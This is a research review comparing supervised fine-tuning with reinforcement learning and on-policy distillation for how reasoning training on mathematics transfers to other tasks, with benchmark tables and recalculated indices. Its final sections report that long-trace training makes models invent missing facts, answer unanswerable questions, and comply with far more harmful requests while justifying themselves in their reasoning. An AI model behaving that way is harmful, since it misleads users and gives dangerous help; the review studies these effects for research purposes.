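"SFT memorizes, RL generalizes," a January 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, compares the two methods by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5 to 15.0 percent, while SFT lowered it to 3.4 percent.

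The effect was larger in a navigation task, where the model learned to give directions by compass point and then had to give them as left and right. In the text version, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while SFT cut it to 1.3 percent. The SFT model probably kept answering in compass points.

This is a narrower test than transfer between domains, because the game stays the same and only a rule changes. The training also involved no long chains of thought, as Ren and colleagues point out. Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT so that it would answer in a usable format, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning.

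### The same questions, two methods

Huan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models trained to reason about mathematics. They tested more than 20 released models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than SFT models, which often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning. Model size and family predicted transfer less consistently. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for reinforcement learning across languages, in models trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Base.

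Released models differ in more than their training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran the matched comparison mentioned earlier. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics questions, once with SFT on long traces generated by Qwen3-32B and once with RLVR using GRPO. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Start | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME25 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
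| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
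| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT and RLVR scored within four points of each other on three of the four mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA-Diamond. But SFT lowered the LiveCodeBench score by about 8 points while RLVR raised it by 11, and SFT lost heavily on all four tasks in the bottom rows.

Some of those losses look like formatting problems. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50 percent, and a model that scores 2.3 percent is probably giving answers that the scoring program can't read. Correct answers in CoQA are short, and a model that has just learned to write thousands of tokens may no longer give short replies. A user would still notice such failures, but they don't show that the model has lost knowledge.

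### Working out the Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise these results with two values of the Transferability Index, one for other reasoning tasks and one for tasks that need little reasoning. Each value is the average relative gain on that group of tasks as a percentage of the average relative gain on mathematics.

The RLVR model's relative gains on the four mathematics benchmarks are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, an average of 1.76. Its relative gains on the four other reasoning benchmarks, from GPQA-Diamond to HeadQA, are 0.35, 0.37, 5.11 and 0.07, an average of 1.48. The index is therefore 100 × 1.48 / 1.76, or about 84. The same calculation for the SFT model gives about 86.

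The October 2025 text of the paper gives 79.6 for RLVR and 68.6 for SFT, which puts RLVR clearly ahead. But recalculating both figures from the scores in the paper's table gives different values, which put the two methods level. The same calculation does reproduce the paper's figures for tasks that need little reasoning.

Neither version is a good guide, because ACPBench dominates both. The starting model scored 10.7 percent on it, so a rise of about 55 points counts as a relative gain of more than 500 percent. A third model, which Huan and colleagues trained on the teacher's short solutions, reached 69.3 percent. An equally large jump after such different training suggests that the starting model had trouble formatting its answers. CoQA, on which the starting model scored 10.0 percent, has a similar effect on the second index.

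| Transferability Index | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, printed | 68.6 | 79.6 |
| Other reasoning, recalculated | 85.7 | 83.9 |
| Other reasoning, without ACPBench | −0.5 | 15.0 |
| Little reasoning, printed | −41.2 | 29.3 |
| Little reasoning, without CoQA | −37.4 | 4.6 |

Without ACPBench, the planning test, RLVR regains its lead, but both indices are much lower. Most of the apparently strong transfer to other reasoning tasks came from that test. Without CoQA, the RLVR model's improvement on the remaining three tasks nearly disappears, while the SFT model's losses stay about the same.

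Dividing by the gain in mathematics also inflates the index when that gain is small. The model trained on short solutions has the highest index on other reasoning, 741.5, because it improved so little at mathematics. Changes in points are easier to interpret. Averaged across GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and HeadQA, RLVR added 9.5 points and SFT added 0.9, which supports Huan and colleagues' ranking of the two methods without relying on the index.

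### How far did each model move?

Huan and colleagues then measured how much each method had changed the model. One measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token and grows as those probabilities differ more. On MATH500, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 for the RLVR model and 0.372 for the model trained on short solutions. On IFEval, where the training did not need to change the model's behavior, the divergences were 0.019 and 0.283, respectively. The RLVR model scored 70.0 percent on IFEval and the other scored 41.4 percent, so the model that had changed more also lost more performance.

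When asked to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the RLVR model used 14 tokens whose rank had changed from the base model's ranking, while the SFT model used 158. Many of the SFT model's were words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". It had carried the style of a long mathematics trace over to a task that hardly needs one. Part of the difference must come from length, since a longer response has more tokens whose rank can change.

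Changes in the models' internal activations fit the explanation less well. For each layer, the researchers measured how far the average activation had moved along the two directions in which activations vary most. The last column gives each model's average score on the four tasks that need little reasoning, where the base model averaged 45.7 percent.

| Model | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on tasks needing little reasoning | Score on those tasks |
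|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT on long traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT on short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

On mathematics, the SFT models moved more than twice as far from the starting checkpoint as the RLVR model. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the RLVR model and the SFT model trained on long traces moved almost equally far. The RLVR model gained about 8 points on these tasks, while the long-trace model lost about 25. The SFT model trained on short solutions moved three times as far as either and lost less than the long-trace model. By this measure, how far a model moves does not predict how much its scores fall.

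The two methods also differed in more than one way, so in the October 2025 text Huan and colleagues could only say that RLVR did better. Their ICML 2026 version adds ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time. They now name on-policy fine-tuning as the key to transfer, whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

### Why a model's own text changes it less

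Suppose a model solves an equation correctly by algebra in 30 percent of its attempts and by trying values in 10 percent. The other 60 percent are wrong. Training could remove the wrong attempts and keep the two good methods in their old proportions, 75 to 25. It could also teach the model to always try values, or to use a method from the teacher that the model had used once in a thousand attempts. All three models would then score 100 percent, but their KL divergences from the starting model would differ:

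- old proportions kept: ln(1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.9
- always trying values: ln(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.3
- always using the teacher's method: ln(1 / 0.001) ≈ 6.9

The first solution is the closest possible to the starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards solutions like this. This training can reinforce only what the model already writes, so it mostly shifts probability from wrong attempts to right ones. SFT pulls the model towards whatever the teacher wrote, however unlikely the model was to write it. They prove the result for an idealised form of training, and real RLVR won't keep the methods' proportions exactly. It may favour algebra and drop the rarer method, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that RLVR loses some rare solutions. Even then, the divergence would be about 1.2, far below that of the teacher's method.

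*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model where each answer follows one of several strategies, prolonged SFT leaves the student using only the strategies that the teacher's examples favour.

To test whether distance explains forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of digits. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could succeed in many ways, some closer to its earlier behaviour than others. They then checked how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In a language model with 3 billion parameters, it accounted for 71 percent.

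One of their controls separates the effect of distance from the effect of reinforcement learning. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So a teacher's text does no special harm if it is close to what the student would have written.

SFT and RLVR differ in where the training text comes from and in whether the model learns from wrong attempts. In another control, Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by testing an on-policy method that learns only from correct attempts and an off-policy method that also learns from wrong ones. The on-policy method behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning and the off-policy method behaved like SFT, so the source of the text seems to matter more.

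Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They describe a model's outputs as a mixture of two clusters, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT penalises the model for giving low probability to any of the teacher's text, and the quickest way to raise that probability may be to take probability from the old cluster. On-policy training penalises the model for its own low-scoring text, so it can move the new cluster into place without changing the old one.

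They also tested other possible reasons why reinforcement learning forgets less. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference, which fits with the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped it. The way the algorithm calculates advantages made little difference either. Training on text the model had recently generated did reduce forgetting. The text didn't have to come from the latest version of the model, since SFT on correct responses generated at the start of each pass through the data also helped.

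*One-Token Rollout* (2025) applies on-policy training to a fixed set of texts written by a teacher. At each position, the model being trained samples several candidate tokens, and the method rewards those that match the teacher's next token. The context is always the teacher's text, so the training is on-policy for only one token at a time. It still improved on standard SFT.

### Keeping old abilities and gaining new ones

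Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. studied the loss of old abilities. Their results can explain why the RLVR model in Huan et al.'s experiment still scored 70 percent on IFEval, but not, by themselves, why it gained 15 points on GPQA-Diamond and 11 on LiveCodeBench.

Still, a gain in one ability may show up in scores only if the model keeps its others. To do better on a programming benchmark after mathematics training, a model has to reason more carefully and still be able to structure a working program. If SFT improves its reasoning but damages its ability to structure programs, its score can fall even though it has learned something useful, and from the scores alone this would look like no transfer.

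A large change may also have benefits that a small one lacks. In the steering experiments, base models recovered 76 percent of the gap to RLVR-trained versions but only 11 percent of the gap to versions trained with SFT on a teacher's traces, which suggests that SFT adds more that is new. If so, SFT might help more in other domains, provided that training lasts long enough to repair the damage.

### Longer supervised training

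Ren and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had stopped SFT too soon. They first trained Qwen3-14B-Base on their 20,000 long mathematics traces for one epoch. As in earlier work, mathematics improved a great deal, some benchmarks in other domains improved only slightly, and scores for instruction following and open-ended answers fell. A lower learning rate made the transfer even weaker.

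They then trained for eight epochs and tracked the scores. On several benchmarks outside mathematics, the scores fell early in training, recovered, and ended above the base model's. By the end, the trained model scored 68.9 percent on IFEval, compared with 64.2 for the base model, and 72.8 on HaluEval, compared with 54.7.

Huan and colleagues had used the same base model and mathematics traces from the same teacher, but in their SFT run those two scores fell to 42.3 and 2.3. The starting scores differ because the studies scored their models differently, so only the direction of change is comparable. Still, SFT on long traces clearly doesn't have to ruin these abilities. Ren and colleagues saw the same dip and recovery with Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from another family. Gemma3-27B also made large gains late in training, though its scores fluctuated more.

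Response length did the opposite, rising sharply at first and then falling, and the longest responses tended to have the lowest scores. Early in training, the student models wrote long responses but kept exploring unproductive approaches. Later, they reached correct answers with shorter traces. They seem to have learned to imitate the form of long reasoning before they learned to solve problems with it.

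In an online discussion of the paper, Ren and colleagues suggested that the dip comes from the shift from pretraining text to long traces, and that RLVR should largely avoid it because the model trains on its own text. They had not tested this on RLVR checkpoints. If they are right, on-policy training has a real advantage early in training, and a comparison after one epoch measures SFT near its worst point.

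Training for more epochs updates the model more times and also repeats each example more often. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640 and varied the other settings. A batch is the set of examples used for one update. Scores are in percent.

| Training | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
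| 20,000 examples, once, batches of 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 70.5 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, 8 times, batches of 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 73.6 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, 8 times, batches of 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |

The runs in the second and third rows used the same number of updates and examples per update. Training on 2,500 examples eight times beat training on 20,000 once, by 14 points on AIME24 and by 13 on GPQA-Diamond. HaluEval was an exception, with 75.2 percent after one pass and 72.6 after eight. The gains from repetition are hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT transfers badly because it memorises, since repetition should increase memorisation. The run in the last row did best on every benchmark in the table, but it also processed eight times as much text as each of the other two.

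In most of their mathematics experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang and colleagues similarly found that one pass over a set of examples did worse than two passes over half of them. The difference persisted after reinforcement learning.

Ren and colleagues had to use aggressive training settings before repeating the data did clear harm. Sixteen epochs did no general harm when the learning rate declined over the run. With a constant learning rate, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. Doubling that constant rate made scores fall broadly, including in mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

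The small disturbance explanation does not easily account for the recovery. After eight epochs, the model had presumably moved further from its starting checkpoint than after one, yet it had lost less. However, Ren and colleagues did not measure the distance, and the model's outputs on unrelated tasks may have moved away at first and then come back. Tracking the KL divergence on IFEval prompts throughout the eight epochs would show whether this happened.

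Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO. Both runs started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same questions, batch size, maximum response length and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, two in mathematics and three in other domains (LiveCodeBench, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Results on general abilities such as following instructions were mixed.

This doesn't establish that SFT is better. The two runs used different amounts of computation, and only the SFT run could draw on reasoning from a larger model. GRPO's results also depend on the choice of reward, and its training can stall when the model's attempts become too similar. But the ranking of the two methods evidently depends on the training recipe, since Huan and colleagues found RLVR ahead by 19 points on LiveCodeBench, while Ren and colleagues found SFT ahead.

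### A teacher that grades the student's own text

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, as RLVR does, and gives it a teacher's guidance on every token, as SFT does. This makes it a useful test of which feature affects transfer.

For each token in the student's response, the training signal is

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the signal is +1.1. No program checks the answer, so the questions don't need known solutions.

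*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, August 2026) used this method to study transfer. The main students were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which already reasoned at length. Some teachers started from the same checkpoint as the student and were trained further, mostly with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Others came from a different base model.

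When the teacher and student had the same origin, the subject of the practice questions hardly mattered. Students that practised only on mathematics questions came close to the teacher's score on LiveCodeBench, about as close as students that practised on programming. Students that practised on code, science or instruction-following prompts also improved at mathematics, and their gains extended to questions in Chinese and to long problems made by chaining several together.

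The difficulty of the questions hardly mattered either. Li, Kong and colleagues selected math problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts or in none, and students trained on 25,000 of either kind ended with nearly identical scores. Even simple school word problems gave over 80 percent of the usual gain. The teacher couldn't pass on solutions to problems it hadn't solved, so the students must have learned how it approaches problems.

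The teacher had already learned the mathematics, and the student started from the same weights, so the result doesn't show that practising chemistry teaches a model mathematics. Reinforcement learning had probably changed how the teacher responded in much the same way across all kinds of questions, so a student could learn that change from the teacher's answers to almost any set of them. If so, the result supports the view that RLVR on mathematics alters a model's general way of working, and that the alteration is small enough for another copy to learn in full.

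Teachers' weaknesses also transferred to the student. One teacher, JustRL, was strong at mathematics but worse than its student at science. Training with it lowered the student's GPQA-Diamond score, whether the training questions were about mathematics or science.

Teachers built on a different base model from the student's were much less effective, even when they were strong. Light-R1-14B scores higher than Polaris-7B at mathematics, but it produced a much weaker 7B student because only Polaris shared the student's base model. Students whose teachers had a different base model improved mainly on the kind of question they had practised. On LiveCodeBench, those trained on mathematics questions scored well below those trained on programming questions.

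These students also trained entirely on their own text, so on-policy training is not enough to guarantee broad transfer. Li, Kong and colleagues compared the student's 16 most likely next tokens with the teacher's. When the models shared an origin, the two lists overlapped more at the start, and the overlap grew during training. With a teacher of different origin, the overlap stayed flat or shrank. Training with such a teacher had made the student agree with it on the practised questions but had not brought the two models closer in general.

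Shared origin also mattered more than whether the teacher had learned by SFT or by reinforcement learning. In a small comparison, the 7B student came close to matching both an SFT-trained teacher and an RLVR-trained teacher of the same origin. The researchers call this result preliminary and say that in large training runs, students often fail to match SFT-trained teachers.

The effect of origin was strong enough to outweigh the benefit of training on more mathematics questions. In one run, the 7B student learned mathematics questions from Light-R1-14B and science and instruction-following questions from Polaris-7B. As the share of mathematics questions rose, the student got worse at all four mathematics tests. Each added question was graded by Light-R1, which has a different origin from the student, and replaced a science or instruction-following question graded by Polaris. Those Polaris-graded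 questions had been improving the student's mathematics too.

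## What must the model and the data supply, and what gets worse?

Training on long traces works only if the model can learn from them and the solutions they contain are worth imitating. Even then, some unwanted habits also transfer. A model that has learned to keep working on mathematics problems may also keep working when it should follow a formatting instruction, say that a question has no answer, or refuse a harmful request.

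### Four sizes of one model

To test the effect of model size, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same 20,000 long mathematics traces, with the same settings. They also trained a copy of each model on short solutions, which are the same traces with the thinking removed. Scores are in percent. The last column gives the average answer length on GPQA-Diamond, where answers were limited to 32,768 tokens.

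| Model | Training | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 5.7 | 9.1 | 14.3 | 22.0 | 3,800 |
| 1.7B | Short solutions | 5.7 | 8.6 | 27.1 | 35.6 | 1,800 |
| 1.7B | Long traces | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 33.7 | 28,200 |
| 4B | None | 11.0 | 20.6 | 14.6 | 35.5 | 12,700 |
| 4B | Short solutions | 11.7 | 22.0 | 38.2 | 59.0 | 2,300 |
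| 4B | Long traces | 30.7 | 24.4 | 37.9 | 64.8 | 18,800 |
| 8B | None | 12.0 | 29.1 | 37.5 | 55.2 | 1,200 |
| 8B | Short solutions | 13.3 | 31.8 | 45.1 | 60.9 | 1,800 |
| 8B | Long traces | 47.7 | 31.0 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 14,000 |
| 14B | None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 1,000 |
| 14B | Short solutions | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 1,700 |
| 14B | Long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 9,000 |

(The starting scores on GPQA-Diamond are those in the paper's appendix.)

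The 14B model gained on every benchmark. The 4B and 8B models gained a great deal in mathematics, but in code and science, long traces helped them little more than short solutions did. On LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond, the difference between long traces and short solutions was at most 3.4 points for the two smaller models, compared with about 15 points for the 14B model.

Training on long traces raised the 1.7B model's MMLU-Pro score by almost 12 points, although the paper describes the model's gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks. Training on short solutions raised the score slightly more, so the length of the reasoning probably had little to do with the gain. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 9.4 percent after training on long traces, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its responses averaged 28,200 tokens, so many of them must have reached the token limit before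 giving an answer.

The older Qwen2.5 family shows the same pattern. After training on long traces, the 3B model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 21.0 to 10.4 percent, while the 14B model's score rose from 28.6 to 55.6 percent.

### Does a small model copy only the surface?

Ren and colleagues think weaker models imitate the form of long reasoning without learning to use it. In one of their examples, a number theory problem, the 1.7B model found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space. The 14B model checked each candidate, confirmed the result another way and stopped.

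They also compared the probabilities that the trained 1.7B and 14B models assigned to each token in 11 long traces from the training data. The 14B model most often had a large advantage on words such as "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check". This suggests that the small model learned the calculations better than it learned when to change course. But the researchers ranked words by how often the advantage occurred, which favours words that are common in the traces. Mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "digits" also ranked high.

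The small model may also have lacked the knowledge to finish the problems, in which case rechecking its work would not have helped. Or it may have needed more training. At the end of the run, its MMLU-Pro score was still rising slowly and its answers on that benchmark were getting shorter. The learning rate had fallen almost to zero by then, so the slow progress doesn't show that the model had reached its limit.

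Forcing the model to stop and answer would help separate these possibilities. When Liu and colleagues did this with a medical model that kept rechecking its work, the model's score rose by about 5 points. If the 1.7B model also improved, some of its traces must have contained usable reasoning that it failed to turn into an answer. If it didn't, missing knowledge or poor reasoning would be a more likely cause.

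A model's size and starting score are not enough to predict how well it will do after training. Qwen2.5-14B started with lower mathematics scores than Qwen3-4B, yet after the same training it beat Qwen3-8B by 14 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 on GPQA-Diamond. InternLM2.5-20B, the largest of these models, reached only 26.0 percent on LiveCodeBench and 41.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Ren and colleagues suspect that what a model learned in pretraining matters as much as its size, but they did not vary the pretraining data.

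### Larger models under reinforcement learning

Hu and colleagues audited released RLVR models and concluded that larger models do not transfer better. They compared smaller and larger versions within four model families. On average, the larger version's change in score was 9.6 points better inside the training domains and 8.0 points better outside them. The conclusion is based on the 1.6-point gap between these figures, although performance outside the training domains also improved with size.

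These averages come from only six comparisons. Three involve the Absolute Zero family, whose scores probably reflect formatting problems, and another compares a Llama model with a Qwen model. In the remaining two families, the larger version did 8 to 10 points worse outside its training domain. But those larger versions had hardly any gains to carry over. DeepCoder-14B lost 1.9 points in code, its training domain, and OREAL-32B gained 0.6 in mathematics.

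The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Ren and colleagues started from base models that had much to learn from long traces, while most models in the audit had already received a good deal of training before RLVR. A fair test of the effect of model size under RLVR would require training several sizes of one base model with the same recipe.

### Clean solutions and careless ones

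The quality of the solutions matters even when they are short. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on human-written solutions to the same 20,000 problems. These were of mixed quality, and some skipped steps. The clean solutions in the table are the short ones from the size experiment, written by Qwen3-32B. Scores are in percent.

| Solutions | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
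|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Human-written, mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Clean, model-written | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |

Training on the human-written solutions lowered every score in the table, including the mathematics score, and longer training reversed only part of the drop. A researcher who used only this data could easily conclude that SFT on mathematics doesn't transfer.

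Some of the loss in code may occur because the model fails to stop generating. Training the 8B model on human-written solutions cut its LiveCodeBench score from 29.1 to 7.9 percent, while its average answer grew from 1,500 to 13,800 tokens. On MATH500, the same model's answers averaged only 564 tokens.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of quality, because humans wrote one set of solutions and Qwen3-32B wrote the other. Text from Qwen3-32B is probably closer to what a smaller Qwen3 model would write, and training on familiar text tends to do less damage. But InternLM, which is from another family, also did worse with the human-written solutions, so familiarity is less likely to be the whole explanation. Having Qwen3-32B rewrite the human solutions in its own words, without filling in the missing steps, would separate quality from style.

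### Following instructions

Training on even good long traces can make a model worse at following instructions. Ren and colleagues tested this ability with the IFEval benchmark, grading only the text after the thinking. For all four Qwen3 sizes and InternLM, the model trained on long traces scored 3 to 8 points lower than the one trained on clean short solutions. Training on long traces raised the score above the base model's for the 8B and 14B models and lowered it for the other three. Long programming traces raised the 14B model's score from 64.2 to 73.7 percent, so long reasoning doesn't have to harm instruction following.

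Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested whether reasoning models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. They added one to three instructions, such as using no commas or giving exactly three bullet points, to each of 420 problems and had a program check the replies. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, obeyed all the instructions in only 50.7 percent of cases. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B did so in 15.5 percent.

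These scores don't by themselves show that reasoning training caused a loss. Open-Reasoner-Zero, for example, started from a base model that had never learned to follow instructions. But Fu and colleagues also found that both SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning often made models worse at following instructions, especially as their responses grew longer. Limiting response length improved instruction-following but reduced math accuracy. They suggest that a long trace puts so much text between the instruction and the final answer that the model loses track of the instruction.

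Other losses vary by subject. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that base models trained to reason made large gains, particularly in mathematics and logic, and forgot little overall. Forgetting was moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. The paper attributes much of the gain to better instruction following, which fits the idea that a base model has little of this ability to lose.

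### Inventing facts

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training makes models less accurate about facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer leads models to write more false statements in their reasoning, sometimes even when the answer is correct. This is unsurprising, because the reward doesn't penalize false statements if the final answer is correct.

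*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) finds that the answer depends on how the models were trained. Models that had SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave fewer false answers, while models trained only on another model's traces more often repeated a flawed line of thought or gave an answer that didn't match their reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models invent more facts, but says the effect is still disputed for models trained in both stages. Released models trained in different ways usually also differ in data and size, so the training method may not be the only cause.

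In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the 14B model's improvement on HaluEval depended little on long reasoning. The model scored 70.9 percent after training on clean short solutions and 72.8 percent after training on long traces. HaluEval tests only whether a model can spot invented facts in text it is given, so a model could improve on it while still inventing facts itself.

### Questions that have no answer

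The evidence on whether models say "I don't know" is more consistent. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, because they lack necessary information, rest on a false assumption or have no known answer. Some are ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question removed, so a problem might ask only how many apples Maria has left.

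Two models trained on long traces, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, abstained an average of 24 percent less than the instruction-following models they came from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science. The models often invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their traces but still gave a definite final answer. Giving the models more tokens to reason with improved their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made abstention worse. In a separate series of checkpoints from one training run, the RLVR stage also reduced abstention.

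The GRPO formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard question. In 8 it says it doesn't know, and in the other 8 it guesses, getting 2 right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so a correct guess has an advantage of +2.65, while a wrong guess or an "I don't know" has −0.38. On average, guessing has an advantage of +0.38, so training makes it more common, although three quarters of the guesses were wrong. SFT has a similar bias when researchers keep only traces that end in a correct answer, as in Ren and colleagues' recipe, because no example then shows a model giving up.

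Models may still be able to tell that a question has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can detect unanswerable questions but often answer them anyway, and that a light intervention improves abstention without harming reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that seven reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their instruction-following versions. The reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. The paper also reports that rewarding them for more efficient reasoning improved abstention.

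### Refusing harmful requests

Training on mathematics can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though the data contain nothing harmful. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each response fully complied. They also counted responses whose chain of thought included a justification, such as treating the request as educational. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in percent.

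| Training | Fully complied | Justified itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Clean short solutions | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| Long traces | 53.7 | 67.3 |

Both trained models saw the same problems and final solutions, so the large rise in compliance must come from the thinking portion of the traces or from some effect of its length. Qwen3-8B and InternLM showed the same pattern. The rise in compliance had not reversed by the end of training, unlike the drop in instruction following. The 14B model's compliance averaged 44.8 percent across checkpoints and was above that average at the last checkpoint.

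The figures for self-justification are less reliable. A program flagged a response if its thinking contained more than two phrases from a list that includes warnings about risk and law as well as self-justifications. Longer responses are more likely to contain these phrases, and on ordinary chat requests the long-trace model wrote about five times as much as the short-solution model. Training on short solutions also made the phrases five times as common but raised compliance by only 3 points, so the phrases alone don't lead to compliance. During training on long traces, the rates of self-justification and compliance rose together, with a correlation of 0.98, but anything else that grew steadily over the run could show a similar correlation.

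All three models were base models with no dedicated safety training, so the restraint they lost came from pretraining. The experiment doesn't show how much restraint a commercial model with extensive refusal training would lose.

### Persistence or lost restraint?

Ren and colleagues suggest that weaker refusal is a form of transfer. Training on long traces teaches a model to look for ways around obstacles, and when a request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's own tendency to refuse. If so, the persistence that helps a model solve a hard chemistry problem also leads it to give harmful answers. The findings on abstention fit this account, since a model that rarely gives up will also try to answer questions that have no answer.

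Training may also have damaged or bypassed the model's earlier restraint, with persistence playing little part. Ordinary forgetting could cause the damage, because long traces contain far more text than short solutions and may change the model more. The base models also often refused in their first few words, and a model that has learned to begin every response by thinking may no longer produce those words, even if it still has the tendency to refuse.

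Brief retraining can help test whether a habit has survived, as an experiment on a different ability shows. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same solutions. After instruction tuning, its accuracy was only 59.3 percent, even when they forced it to reason before answering. One update on correct solutions written by the base model raised its accuracy to 84.7 percent, and five updates closed 98 percent of the gap to a model that had seen each solution only once. Recovery this fast suggests that instruction tuning had suppressed the ability without erasing it.

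Researchers could do the same with refusal by giving the long-trace model a few updates on the base model's own refusals, then testing it on other kinds of harmful request. If refusal returned at once and the gains in science and code remained, training had probably suppressed refusal rather than erased it, and the gains did not depend on the model refusing less. The test would not show whether persistence caused the suppression.

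Researchers could test persistence directly by training two copies of a base model on long mathematics traces of equal length. One copy's data would include some unsolvable problems, whose traces would end with the conclusion that no solution exists. Neither copy's data would contain harmful requests or refusals. If persistence is the cause, the copy trained to give up on unsolvable problems should both abstain more often and refuse more harmful requests. If it abstained more but complied with harmful requests just as often, forgetting or a lost opening would be the better explanation.
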